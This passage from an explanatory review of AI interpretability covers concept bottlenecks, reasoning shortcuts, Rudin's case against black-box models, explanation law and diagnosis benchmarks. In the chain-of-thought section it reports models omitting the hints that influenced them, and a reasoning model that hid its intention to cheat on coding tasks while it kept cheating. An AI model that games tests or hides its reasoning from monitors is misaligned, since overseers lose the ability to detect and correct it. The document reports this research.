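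People can correct such a model while it is running. Suppose the bank's model uses two concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1, and approves a loan if this score is positive:

score = 2 × (stable job) − 3 × (missed payment)

For one applicant the network gives 0.9 for a stable job and 0.8 for a missed payment, so the score is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6 and the model rejects the loan. A loan officer finds that the payment arrived on time and sets the second value to 0. The score rises to 1.8 and the model approves the loan. The officer can predict the effect of the correction because the score depends only on these two values. Marra and colleagues add that developers can use such corrections to train the network not to repeat the mistake.

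The developers have to choose the concepts in advance and usually have to label examples of each. If they leave out "pay cut expected", the model cannot properly use the letter announcing one. Label-free versions use pretrained language and vision models to name the concepts automatically, which saves work but can introduce those models' errors.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

A value between 0 and 1 can carry more information than the concept's name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two applicants both have stable jobs, but one has enclosed a letter about a pay cut. The network scores "stable job" at 0.91 for the applicant with the letter and 0.99 for the other. If the bank trains both parts of the model together, the deciding part can learn to treat 0.91 as a warning. An auditor would read "stable job" in both cases and miss the reason the model treated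 the applicants differently.

Leakage also makes corrections less predictable. A loan officer who confirms the job and sets the value to 1 also deletes the hidden information about the pay cut, and the decision may change for a reason the officer cannot see.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, whether an image showed a 4 and whether it showed a 5. None of the images contained a 4 or a 5, so both concepts should have been "no" every time. That would have left the model guessing, yet it did clearly better than chance.

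The bank could close this channel by passing on only "yes" or "no". Both applicants would then have the same value for a stable job, so the deciding part could not distinguish between them. But that part would also lose the useful information in the letter, so a truer explanation can make decisions less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. A concept with only two values can also still have the wrong meaning.

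### Pedestrians read as red lights

A reasoning shortcut, as in the digit example earlier, satisfies the rules while giving the symbols meanings nobody intended. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate the danger with a self-driving car. The rule tells the car to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training data pairs camera images with the correct action, but contains no labels for lights or pedestrians. A network can then learn to report a red light whenever it sees either one:

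| Scene | Correct network reports | Shortcut network reports | Action with either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Red light and pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |

When there is a pedestrian in the road and no traffic light, the shortcut system stops and gives a red light as its reason. The explanation correctly describes how the rule led to the decision to stop, but it is wrong about what was in the street.

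The mistake becomes dangerous if developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives on because the new rule permits it. This thought experiment also shows a weakness of formal verification. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but the car could still hit a real pedestrian if the symbol stays false.

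### Every digit read as 0

In the variant of the digit example from Marra and colleagues, the network is not given the sums. If it reads every image as 0, it satisfies the rule with probability 1, so the loss is −ln 1 = 0. A network that recognised every digit correctly would also have a loss of 0, so training does not favour the correct network, however long it continues.

Telling the system the actual sums rules out this shortcut but may leave others. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example with only two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Its sums would be

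3 + 6 = 9

1 + 4 = 5

and both are correct. A million more images of the same two pairs would not help. Adding the pair 5 + 5 = 10 would, because it forces the network to read 5 as 5 and therefore 4 as 4. The pair 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3, and with it 2. New combinations can thus remove a shortcut that more examples of the old ones would leave in place.

### Why correct answers do not reveal a shortcut

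A network with a reasoning shortcut makes as few mistakes in its final answers as one that interprets the symbols correctly, so testing it on more cases of the same kind doesn't expose the shortcut. In the driving example, both networks would get a perfect score even on a test with every combination of lights and pedestrians.

The 2023 study measured how often this happens when the training data covers every combination. Marconato and colleagues trained neurosymbolic models on two tasks, adding two handwritten digits and working out whether an odd number of three bits are 1. For each of three methods they collected 30 models with nearly perfect training scores, then checked the symbols:

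| Method | Shortcuts in digit addition | Shortcuts in the three-bit task | Either task, with each symbol read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 82.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A network that reads two digits together can swap them and still get the right sum. Reading each digit separately prevents this. On the three-bit task, a single network applied to each bit in turn can't swap 0 and 1 either, because flipping all three bits would change an odd number of 1s to an even number. Separate reading is much harder with street images, where someone first has to establish which part of the image belongs to which object.

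Developers who have labels for the concepts can find a shortcut by comparing those labels with the network's symbols. Without labels, they can train several networks and compare their outputs. If one network identifies a pedestrian where another identifies a red light, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a method that reduces a system's overconfidence in the affected concepts. Ideally, the system's output would show that the object could be a pedestrian or a red light given the training data, instead of identifying a red light with near certainty.

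Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2025 overview that a shortcut does no harm if people need only accurate answers that obey the rules on familiar data. The shortcut matters when someone relies on the symbols themselves, for example to explain a decision, verify a system or reuse its network with different rules.

### How well the remedies work

Researchers usually measure remedies by the F1 score (out of 100), which is high only if a system finds most instances of a concept and raises few false alarms. In a hard version of digit addition, the training data includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. In the 2023 study, a network trained with semantic loss got nearly every sum right, with a score of 99.3, but misread nearly every digit image, with a score of 0.2.

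Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies on this task. The first required the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols, which discourages it from giving different digits the same label. The second rewarded it for using all the symbols about equally often, and the third supplied labels for some of the digits. No remedy worked alone. Combinations raised the digit score to 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks and 96.2 for DeepProbLog, but to only 61.5 for semantic loss.

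Training on a second task can work better. Models that learned addition alone on another small set of digits scored about 0 on recognising the digits, but models that learned addition and multiplication together scored between 98.3 and 99.8. Only 4 and 5 have a sum of 9 and a product of 20, although this does not show which image is which digit. This approach requires a second task that separates the concepts, and there is no obvious one for a driving system.

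*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a few labelled examples as prototypes. The network converts each image into a list of numbers and assigns a new image the concept whose examples have the most similar numbers. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's digit score rose from 4 to 96. On puzzles with coloured shapes, its concept score rose from 25 to 94.

The prototypes account for most of the improvement only on the digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained an ordinary network on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies, and it scored 55 on the digits but 91 on the shapes, so almost any use of the labels would have helped on the shapes. When one of the shape or colour concepts had no label, the prototype system's score fell from 94 to 65, and when two had none, it fell to 42.

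Real streets have been much harder. The 2023 study used driving images with 21 concepts, such as "road clear", and compared DeepProbLog with a concept bottleneck model that could also learn concepts without names:

| System | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a reward for using all symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
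| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Bottleneck model with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points and lowered its action score by about 3. The bottleneck model had the best concept score and nearly the best action score, but its unnamed concepts could also influence the decision. An explanation that listed only the named concepts might leave out the real reason, as with leakage.

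Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 driving images for their prototypes and raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 8 to 16, with large differences between runs. The studies' scores are not directly comparable, since ordinary DeepProbLog scored 39.4 in one and 8 in the other. But the gain on driving images was clearly much smaller than the gain on handwritten digits, where the score rose from 4 to 96.

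*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) concludes that labelling the concepts is the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts, but that such labels are rarely available. In the worst case, this can require labels for every combination of concepts. Developers often choose neurosymbolic methods because a rule can replace labels, but they may still need many of those labels if they want explanations they can trust.

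### Checkable proofs and unexplained lemmas

Anyone can check AlphaProof's finished proofs in Lean, but Chiatti and colleagues note that the system cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma. The proof shows why the theorem is true without showing why the network searched where it did.

This gap does not affect the truth of the theorem, because a valid lemma is valid whether the network found it through insight, a memorised pattern or luck. The gap matters more to someone who wants to learn how to find such lemmas or to predict which problems the system will fail on.

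Go lies between the two cases. AlphaGo's rules guarantee that every move is legal, but not that it is good, and the program cannot explain why a move looks promising. The loan case is less favourable still, because its rule proves that 45% exceeds 40% but nothing in the system checks that the applicant really pays 1,350. An opaque network is easiest to accept when a checker tests the whole claim people care about, and the loan rule tests only part of it.

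### Messages that do not drive the decision

Agents in a team exchange messages in ordinary language, which may be easier to read than a proof. But an agent can act for reasons that don't appear in any message. Suppose the fraud agent writes "employer not found" and the deciding agent gives that as its reason for refusing the loan. If the deciding agent also had the bank statements, it may have refused because of something in them. Messages can also omit what an agent knows, as they usually did in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence.

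In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes that an intermediate result counts as part of the real reasoning only if changing it changes what follows in the way the explanation implies. The bank could test this by running the decision 100 times with the message "employer not found" and 100 times with "employer found", keeping everything else the same. If refusals fell from 95 to 10, the message mattered, but if they fell only to 93, the deciding agent's stated reason was not the main one.

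The bank can also make the deciding agent rely on messages from other agents by giving it only a form with fixed fields, so that it cannot consult the statements. The form then works like a concept bottleneck, and a loan officer can correct a field and see the effect on the decision. The form still doesn't show why the fraud agent filled it in as it did.

Yang wants future language models to have several points like this inside a single computation, where people can inspect and change a meaningful value before the model acts. In one example, an employee checks the amount of a refund before a customer-service system pays it. The paper is an argument without experiments, and it relies on symbols being understandable by construction. That isn't enough, because a network with a reasoning shortcut can use an understandable symbol such as "red light" for a pedestrian. Each of Yang's inspection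 points would also need evidence that its symbols mean what their names suggest.

### What a written chain of thought reveals

A single model can also write out its reasoning, and the text can mention things no developer listed. If a letter announces a pay cut, the model can write that the pay cut worries it, whereas a bottleneck model without that concept cannot. But Yang points out that each word is the output of a complete pass through the network. The text therefore shows the result of each pass but not the computation that produced it.

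In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer. They planted hints in test questions and looked at cases in which a model had used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Models also give unfaithful reasons without planted hints, as Arcuschin and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which Yang cites. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse question separately. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such unfaithful answers was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. That Claude model rarely contradicted itself in this way, yet it usually left out a hint that had influenced it,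 so a percentage for "faithfulness" means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. All these models are now old.

Written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't fully account for the model's computation. A chain of thought is monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect the behaviour they are worried about, such as cheating on a test. When a task is too long for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results, the text has to include some of the reasoning the model relies on, which makes it more likely to contain evidence of that behaviour.

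OpenAI researchers showed in 2025 that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. When they penalised the reasoning model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. Training that makes the chain of thought look better can therefore make it less informative. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Reading the chain of thought may expose problems in one model but not in its successor, so developers need to check whether it still works for each new model.

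### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for reasons inside the network instead of in the text it produces. Single neurons are hard to interpret because a language model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron helps represent many of them. One method therefore describes the network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers name each feature by examining the texts that activate it. They can then trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

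Anthropic researchers used this kind of tracing in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but didn't match the traced computation. Researchers can therefore use tracing to check a model's explanation against independent evidence.

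The method falls far short of fully explaining a model. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they traced a simplified replacement for the network, which may differ from the original. Yang adds that the most powerful tools need so many features that companies cannot efficiently build the tools into products. Training a network so that each direction in its internal space has only one meaning would make it easier to read, but would drastically reduce the number of concepts it could represent.

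People may know what a network represents and still be unable to correct it. Yang cites a 2026 study by Basu and colleagues in which a language model's internal representations were nearly perfect, but changing them did not reliably correct its wrong outputs. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the loan officer can change a value and know exactly how the score will change.

The same tools can help with modular systems. Marra and colleagues suggest using them to investigate how a neural part produced its symbols, which the written rule cannot show. At the bank, a successful trace might show that the network took 1,350 from the wrong column of a statement. The bank could then look for other statements with the same layout.

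## Must a high-stakes decision come with reasons, or is a good record enough?

A neural network's output is hard to explain faithfully, so a bank might point to the network's record instead. Suppose fewer borrowers have defaulted since the bank replaced its 40% rule with an opaque model. When a refused applicant asks why, the bank replies that it can't say, but that the model is usually right. Some researchers think nobody should have to accept that answer when so much is at stake. Others point out that patients have long accepted treatments that nobody could explain.

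### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes between explaining an opaque model and building an interpretable one. A model is opaque, or a "black box", if it is too complicated for people to follow or its owner keeps it secret. Developers usually explain such a model by building a second, simpler one that imitates its outputs. They limit the form of an interpretable model from the start, for example to a few rules or a short sum of points, so people can follow the actual calculation.

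Her main objection is that the second model can't match the first in every case. If it did, the bank could use the second model and discard the first. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is among them.

Two models can agree closely in their predictions while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the tool's scores with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and other facts that are correlated with race. ProPublica's formula could then predict the scores well without calculating them the way COMPAS does. Even if COMPAS doesn't use race directly, it could still disadvantage a racial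 group through those correlated facts.

Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, but it doesn't show why those parts led to that output. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produced nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Complicated models also give people more chances to enter something wrongly. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is

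1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

compared with about 3% for a model that needs only three.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law forbid an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Neither proposal settles what to do when the opaque model performs better.

### The case for relying on a record

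Defenders of opaque models often cite examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with a plausible explanation, on the other hand, did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this theory was wrong. Defenders conclude that careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation, and they add that a doctor's own judgement is often as opaque as a neural network.

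A preference for simpler models can harm patients. If an opaque model makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 cases and an interpretable one makes 500, choosing the interpretable one leads to 200 more mistakes. Some philosophers reply that a hospital should count the mistakes doctors make when using each model. Doctors might make fewer mistakes with the less accurate model if they can tell when to overrule it.

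Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when a record is good enough, which they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of reliability: developers have checked the algorithm's results against known solutions and real data, the results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model, similar systems have a history of success, and experts in the field endorse the algorithm.

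They also object to explanation tools. If a second program is supposed to show how the first one works, people need a reason to believe the second program. If it is also opaque, they have the same problem with it as with the first.

This objection is close to Rudin's own, and it does not apply to a short list of rules that anyone can read. When Durán and Jongsma argue against interpretable models, they mainly suggest that requiring them might defeat the purpose of using AI. That assumes interpretable models are less capable, so much of the disagreement depends on whether they are.

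Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability alone justifies acting on a result. Suppose a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to keep the baby safe, and the prediction doesn't settle which of them is right. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of these arguments but still see reasons for fear.

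### What a track record can and cannot do

A justification can help people find errors, contest a decision, assign responsibility or recognise cases that a system can't handle. A good track record serves some of these purposes much better than others.

A record can show how often a system is wrong if someone eventually learns the right answer. A hospital usually finds out whether a patient had pneumonia, but a bank that refuses an applicant doesn't find out whether she would have repaid. If the bank refuses 1,000 people and 600 of them would have repaid, those 600 mistakes don't appear in its default rate. To measure them, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

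An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. Suppose a model is right in 97.5% of 9,800 ordinary cases but in only 70% of 200 cases involving self-employed applicants. Its overall accuracy is still about 97%. The bank can discover the problem only if it thinks to check the results for the self-employed separately.

A good record could conceal a dangerous error, as a well-known example from medicine shows. Researchers trained models on hospital data to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In the data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Predicting a lower risk for these patients was accurate under existing practice, so a test on past patients would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered them.

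Critics of opaque models conclude that doctors must be able to see such patterns. Defenders reply that the hospital used a prediction for a decision nobody had tested it on, and that the hospital should limit a model to tested uses, as regulators do with drugs. Both remedies would help, but readable rules could expose the problem before a trial put patients at risk.

A good record is least useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. An applicant can dispute a mistake about her payments if she sees the figure the network used, but the network's success with thousands of other people doesn't help her identify the mistake.

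Responsibility depends less on explanation than critics often assume. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. A system's record can show whether a hospital was reasonable or negligent in adopting it, but not whether the hospital or the supplier should pay for a mistake. Rudin points out that a company can profit from a secret risk score while a prisoner suffers the consequences of its errors, which gives the company little reason to be careful.

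A record also covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. This weakens the comparison with aspirin, which is the same molecule in both places. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. Its results could change when a hospital bought new equipment, even if the patients stayed the same.

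An interpretable model can show a judge what it leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. She contrasts it with a points system for predicting arrest within three years of release. That system gives one point for at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24, so a 22-year-old with two prior arrests has a score of 2 and an estimated risk of 73.1%. A judge can see that the current crime isn't on the list, but the list doesn't show how much to adjust the 73.1% to account for it.

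### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or income. Her best-known example is a set of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
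2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, it had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

The example is a strong argument against paying for a secret tool. It is weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Both models are also wrong in about a third of cases, so their equal accuracy may mostly reflect how hard arrests are to predict.

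Although the rules look handwritten, an algorithm called CORELS found them by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe. CORELS uses mathematical results to eliminate huge numbers of lists at once, and found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Larger problems can still be very hard, which is one reason developers often choose opaque models.

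Rudin also explains why accurate simple models might exist in many fields. She calls the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set, a name that recalls a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Limited data often can't distinguish between many models. For example, if a model gets 75% of 1,000 test cases right, the standard error is

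√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

so a model that gets 76% right may not really be better. If the set of nearly equal models is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes a simple one.

The argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, since a thousand good models could all be complicated. Two models that are each 80% accurate can also disagree on as many as 40% of cases, so an applicant's refusal may depend on which one the bank chose. This is a problem for anyone who wants reasons, because an interpretable model would show the applicant how it reached the refusal, but not whether an equally good model would have agreed.

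Experiments on tabular data mostly support Rudin's view that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, and she reports that opaque models did no better on the data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the researchers correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

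The interpretable model in the FICO competition was additive, meaning that it adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

score = f(income) + g(debt payments) + h(years in current job)

Each function can be a curve of any shape, and the bank can plot it to see, for example, where extra debt starts to lower the score sharply. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues tested an additive model that also included functions of some pairs of facts on pneumonia data. Given a randomly chosen patient who died and another who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died 85.8% of the time. A random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees, did so 84.6% of the time. The additive model also made the misleading pattern for asthma visible, so the researchers could remove it.

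*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison. It tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables and, after 68,500 runs, found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model may still lose on a particular table, and opaque models are also improving. In 2025 the developers of TabPFN, a neural network trained beforehand on millions of artificial tables, reported that it beat carefully tuned tree-based methods on small datasets. A bank should therefore compare models on its own data and repeat the comparison when better models appear.

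### Why the results do not carry over to images and free text

These results depend on data in which each column already has a clear meaning. In an X-ray, the raw data are brightness values for perhaps a million pixels. A high value at one pixel could be bone in one patient and the edge of a label in another, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing and predict badly. The network has to learn useful features from the pixels.

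Free text has the same problem. An applicant might write that her hours will fall in June or that her employer is "restructuring". Both may signal a pay cut, though they share no important word. The bank could have a language model fill in a column called "pay cut expected" and use an interpretable model for the decision. But as with label-free concept bottleneck models, the language model's errors would carry over into the decision.

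Rudin suggests building a different form of interpretability into image networks. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons it displays are part of its calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones the researchers built them from. However, a neural network still calculates the similarities, and two patches it scores as similar may not look alike to a person.

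Rudin wrote that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model. Her experience was mainly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, often with data in tables. It provides little evidence about a system that has to read a patient's entire medical history in ordinary language.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation might be imperfect and still help a doctor or loan officer notice an error. Controlled experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

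In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its estimates, and others saw only the results. People who saw a simple model's calculation were better at predicting its estimates. But they didn't follow its good estimates more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload. The simple model was interpretable from the start, so this result is a problem for Rudin as well as for those who rely on later explanations.

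Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by asking people to classify reviews as positive or negative and to answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so the two together had room to do better than either alone. Adding explanations did not clearly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether right or wrong.

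In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The researchers then showed them predictions from an ordinary model or from one with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

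| Model shown | Change in accuracy without a heat map | Change in accuracy with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have exposed the bias, but they reduced its harm by only about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment used written cases in an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients. Even so, the result gives little reason to treat a heat map as a safeguard.

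Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist then in Toronto, warned of this danger in the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*. She and her colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of one of her talks, recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases instead. An auditor can compare explanations for thousands of patients and notice that a network often relies on the label of an X-ray machine, which is much harder for a doctor with one patient and a few minutes.

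Explanations seem most useful when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Similarly, a bank could show the loan officer the figure a network extracted next to the line of the bank statement it came from. The officer could then spot a misread number without knowing how the network works.

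### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still demand human involvement and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

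Rudin complained that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered part of this question in February 2025, when it ruled that the explanation must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The case concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025).

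The court required the firm to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, and the firm didn't have to publish its algorithm. It could, for example, tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a firm claiming the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

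So a good record would not satisfy the court, but an opaque model might if the bank can accurately describe how it used the applicant's data. Rudin doubts that a statement such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" is generally enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person, and the statement doesn't show how to account for facts outside the database.

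In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU adopted the part on AI in 2026, but the rest is still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027, according to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

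An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Article 86 could help a loan applicant when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing an AI system's assessment, because that decision may not count as solely automated.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for classifying and controlling high-risk systems. For the group that includes credit assessment, those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. A refused applicant could therefore argue that the right already applies, while the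 bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before neural networks were common in banking. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards, and citing the model's good record wouldn't be enough either.

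Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that gets its reasons from a second model of the kind Rudin criticises may not meet this requirement. If the second model gives "short employment history" as the reason but the original relied on recent missed payments, the lender has given the wrong reason, even if the two models' decisions closely agree.

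The required explanation can still lack detail, because the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For the applicant with debt payments of 1,350 on an income of 3,000, "debt payments too high in relation to income" could be enough. She would learn what to check and could discover a misread figure. But she would not learn that the limit was 40%, or how much debt she would have to pay off if the figure was right.

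## Medical diagnosis: single models against panels of agents

Diagnosis seems well suited to teams of agents, since specialists in hospitals already discuss difficult cases together. In many tests of medical AI, the system receives a complete, tidy case and has to give an answer, but a doctor starts with much less information and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop.

### How the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark works

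*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft paper by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test of step-by-step diagnosis called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system under test can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

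A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only when someone asks for it. It rejects vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If someone orders a test that the published case never mentions, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents test results, so they may be clearer than real ones even if they don't give the diagnosis away. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses found none that did. But in one published transcript, Microsoft's system ordered a biopsy and bone X-rays, and the invented results closely matched what the system had just described as evidence for its leading hypothesis.

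Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Each case costs $300 per visit plus the price of the tests, which comes mostly from the 2023 price list of a large US health system.

### Five roles for one model

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors:

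- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities.
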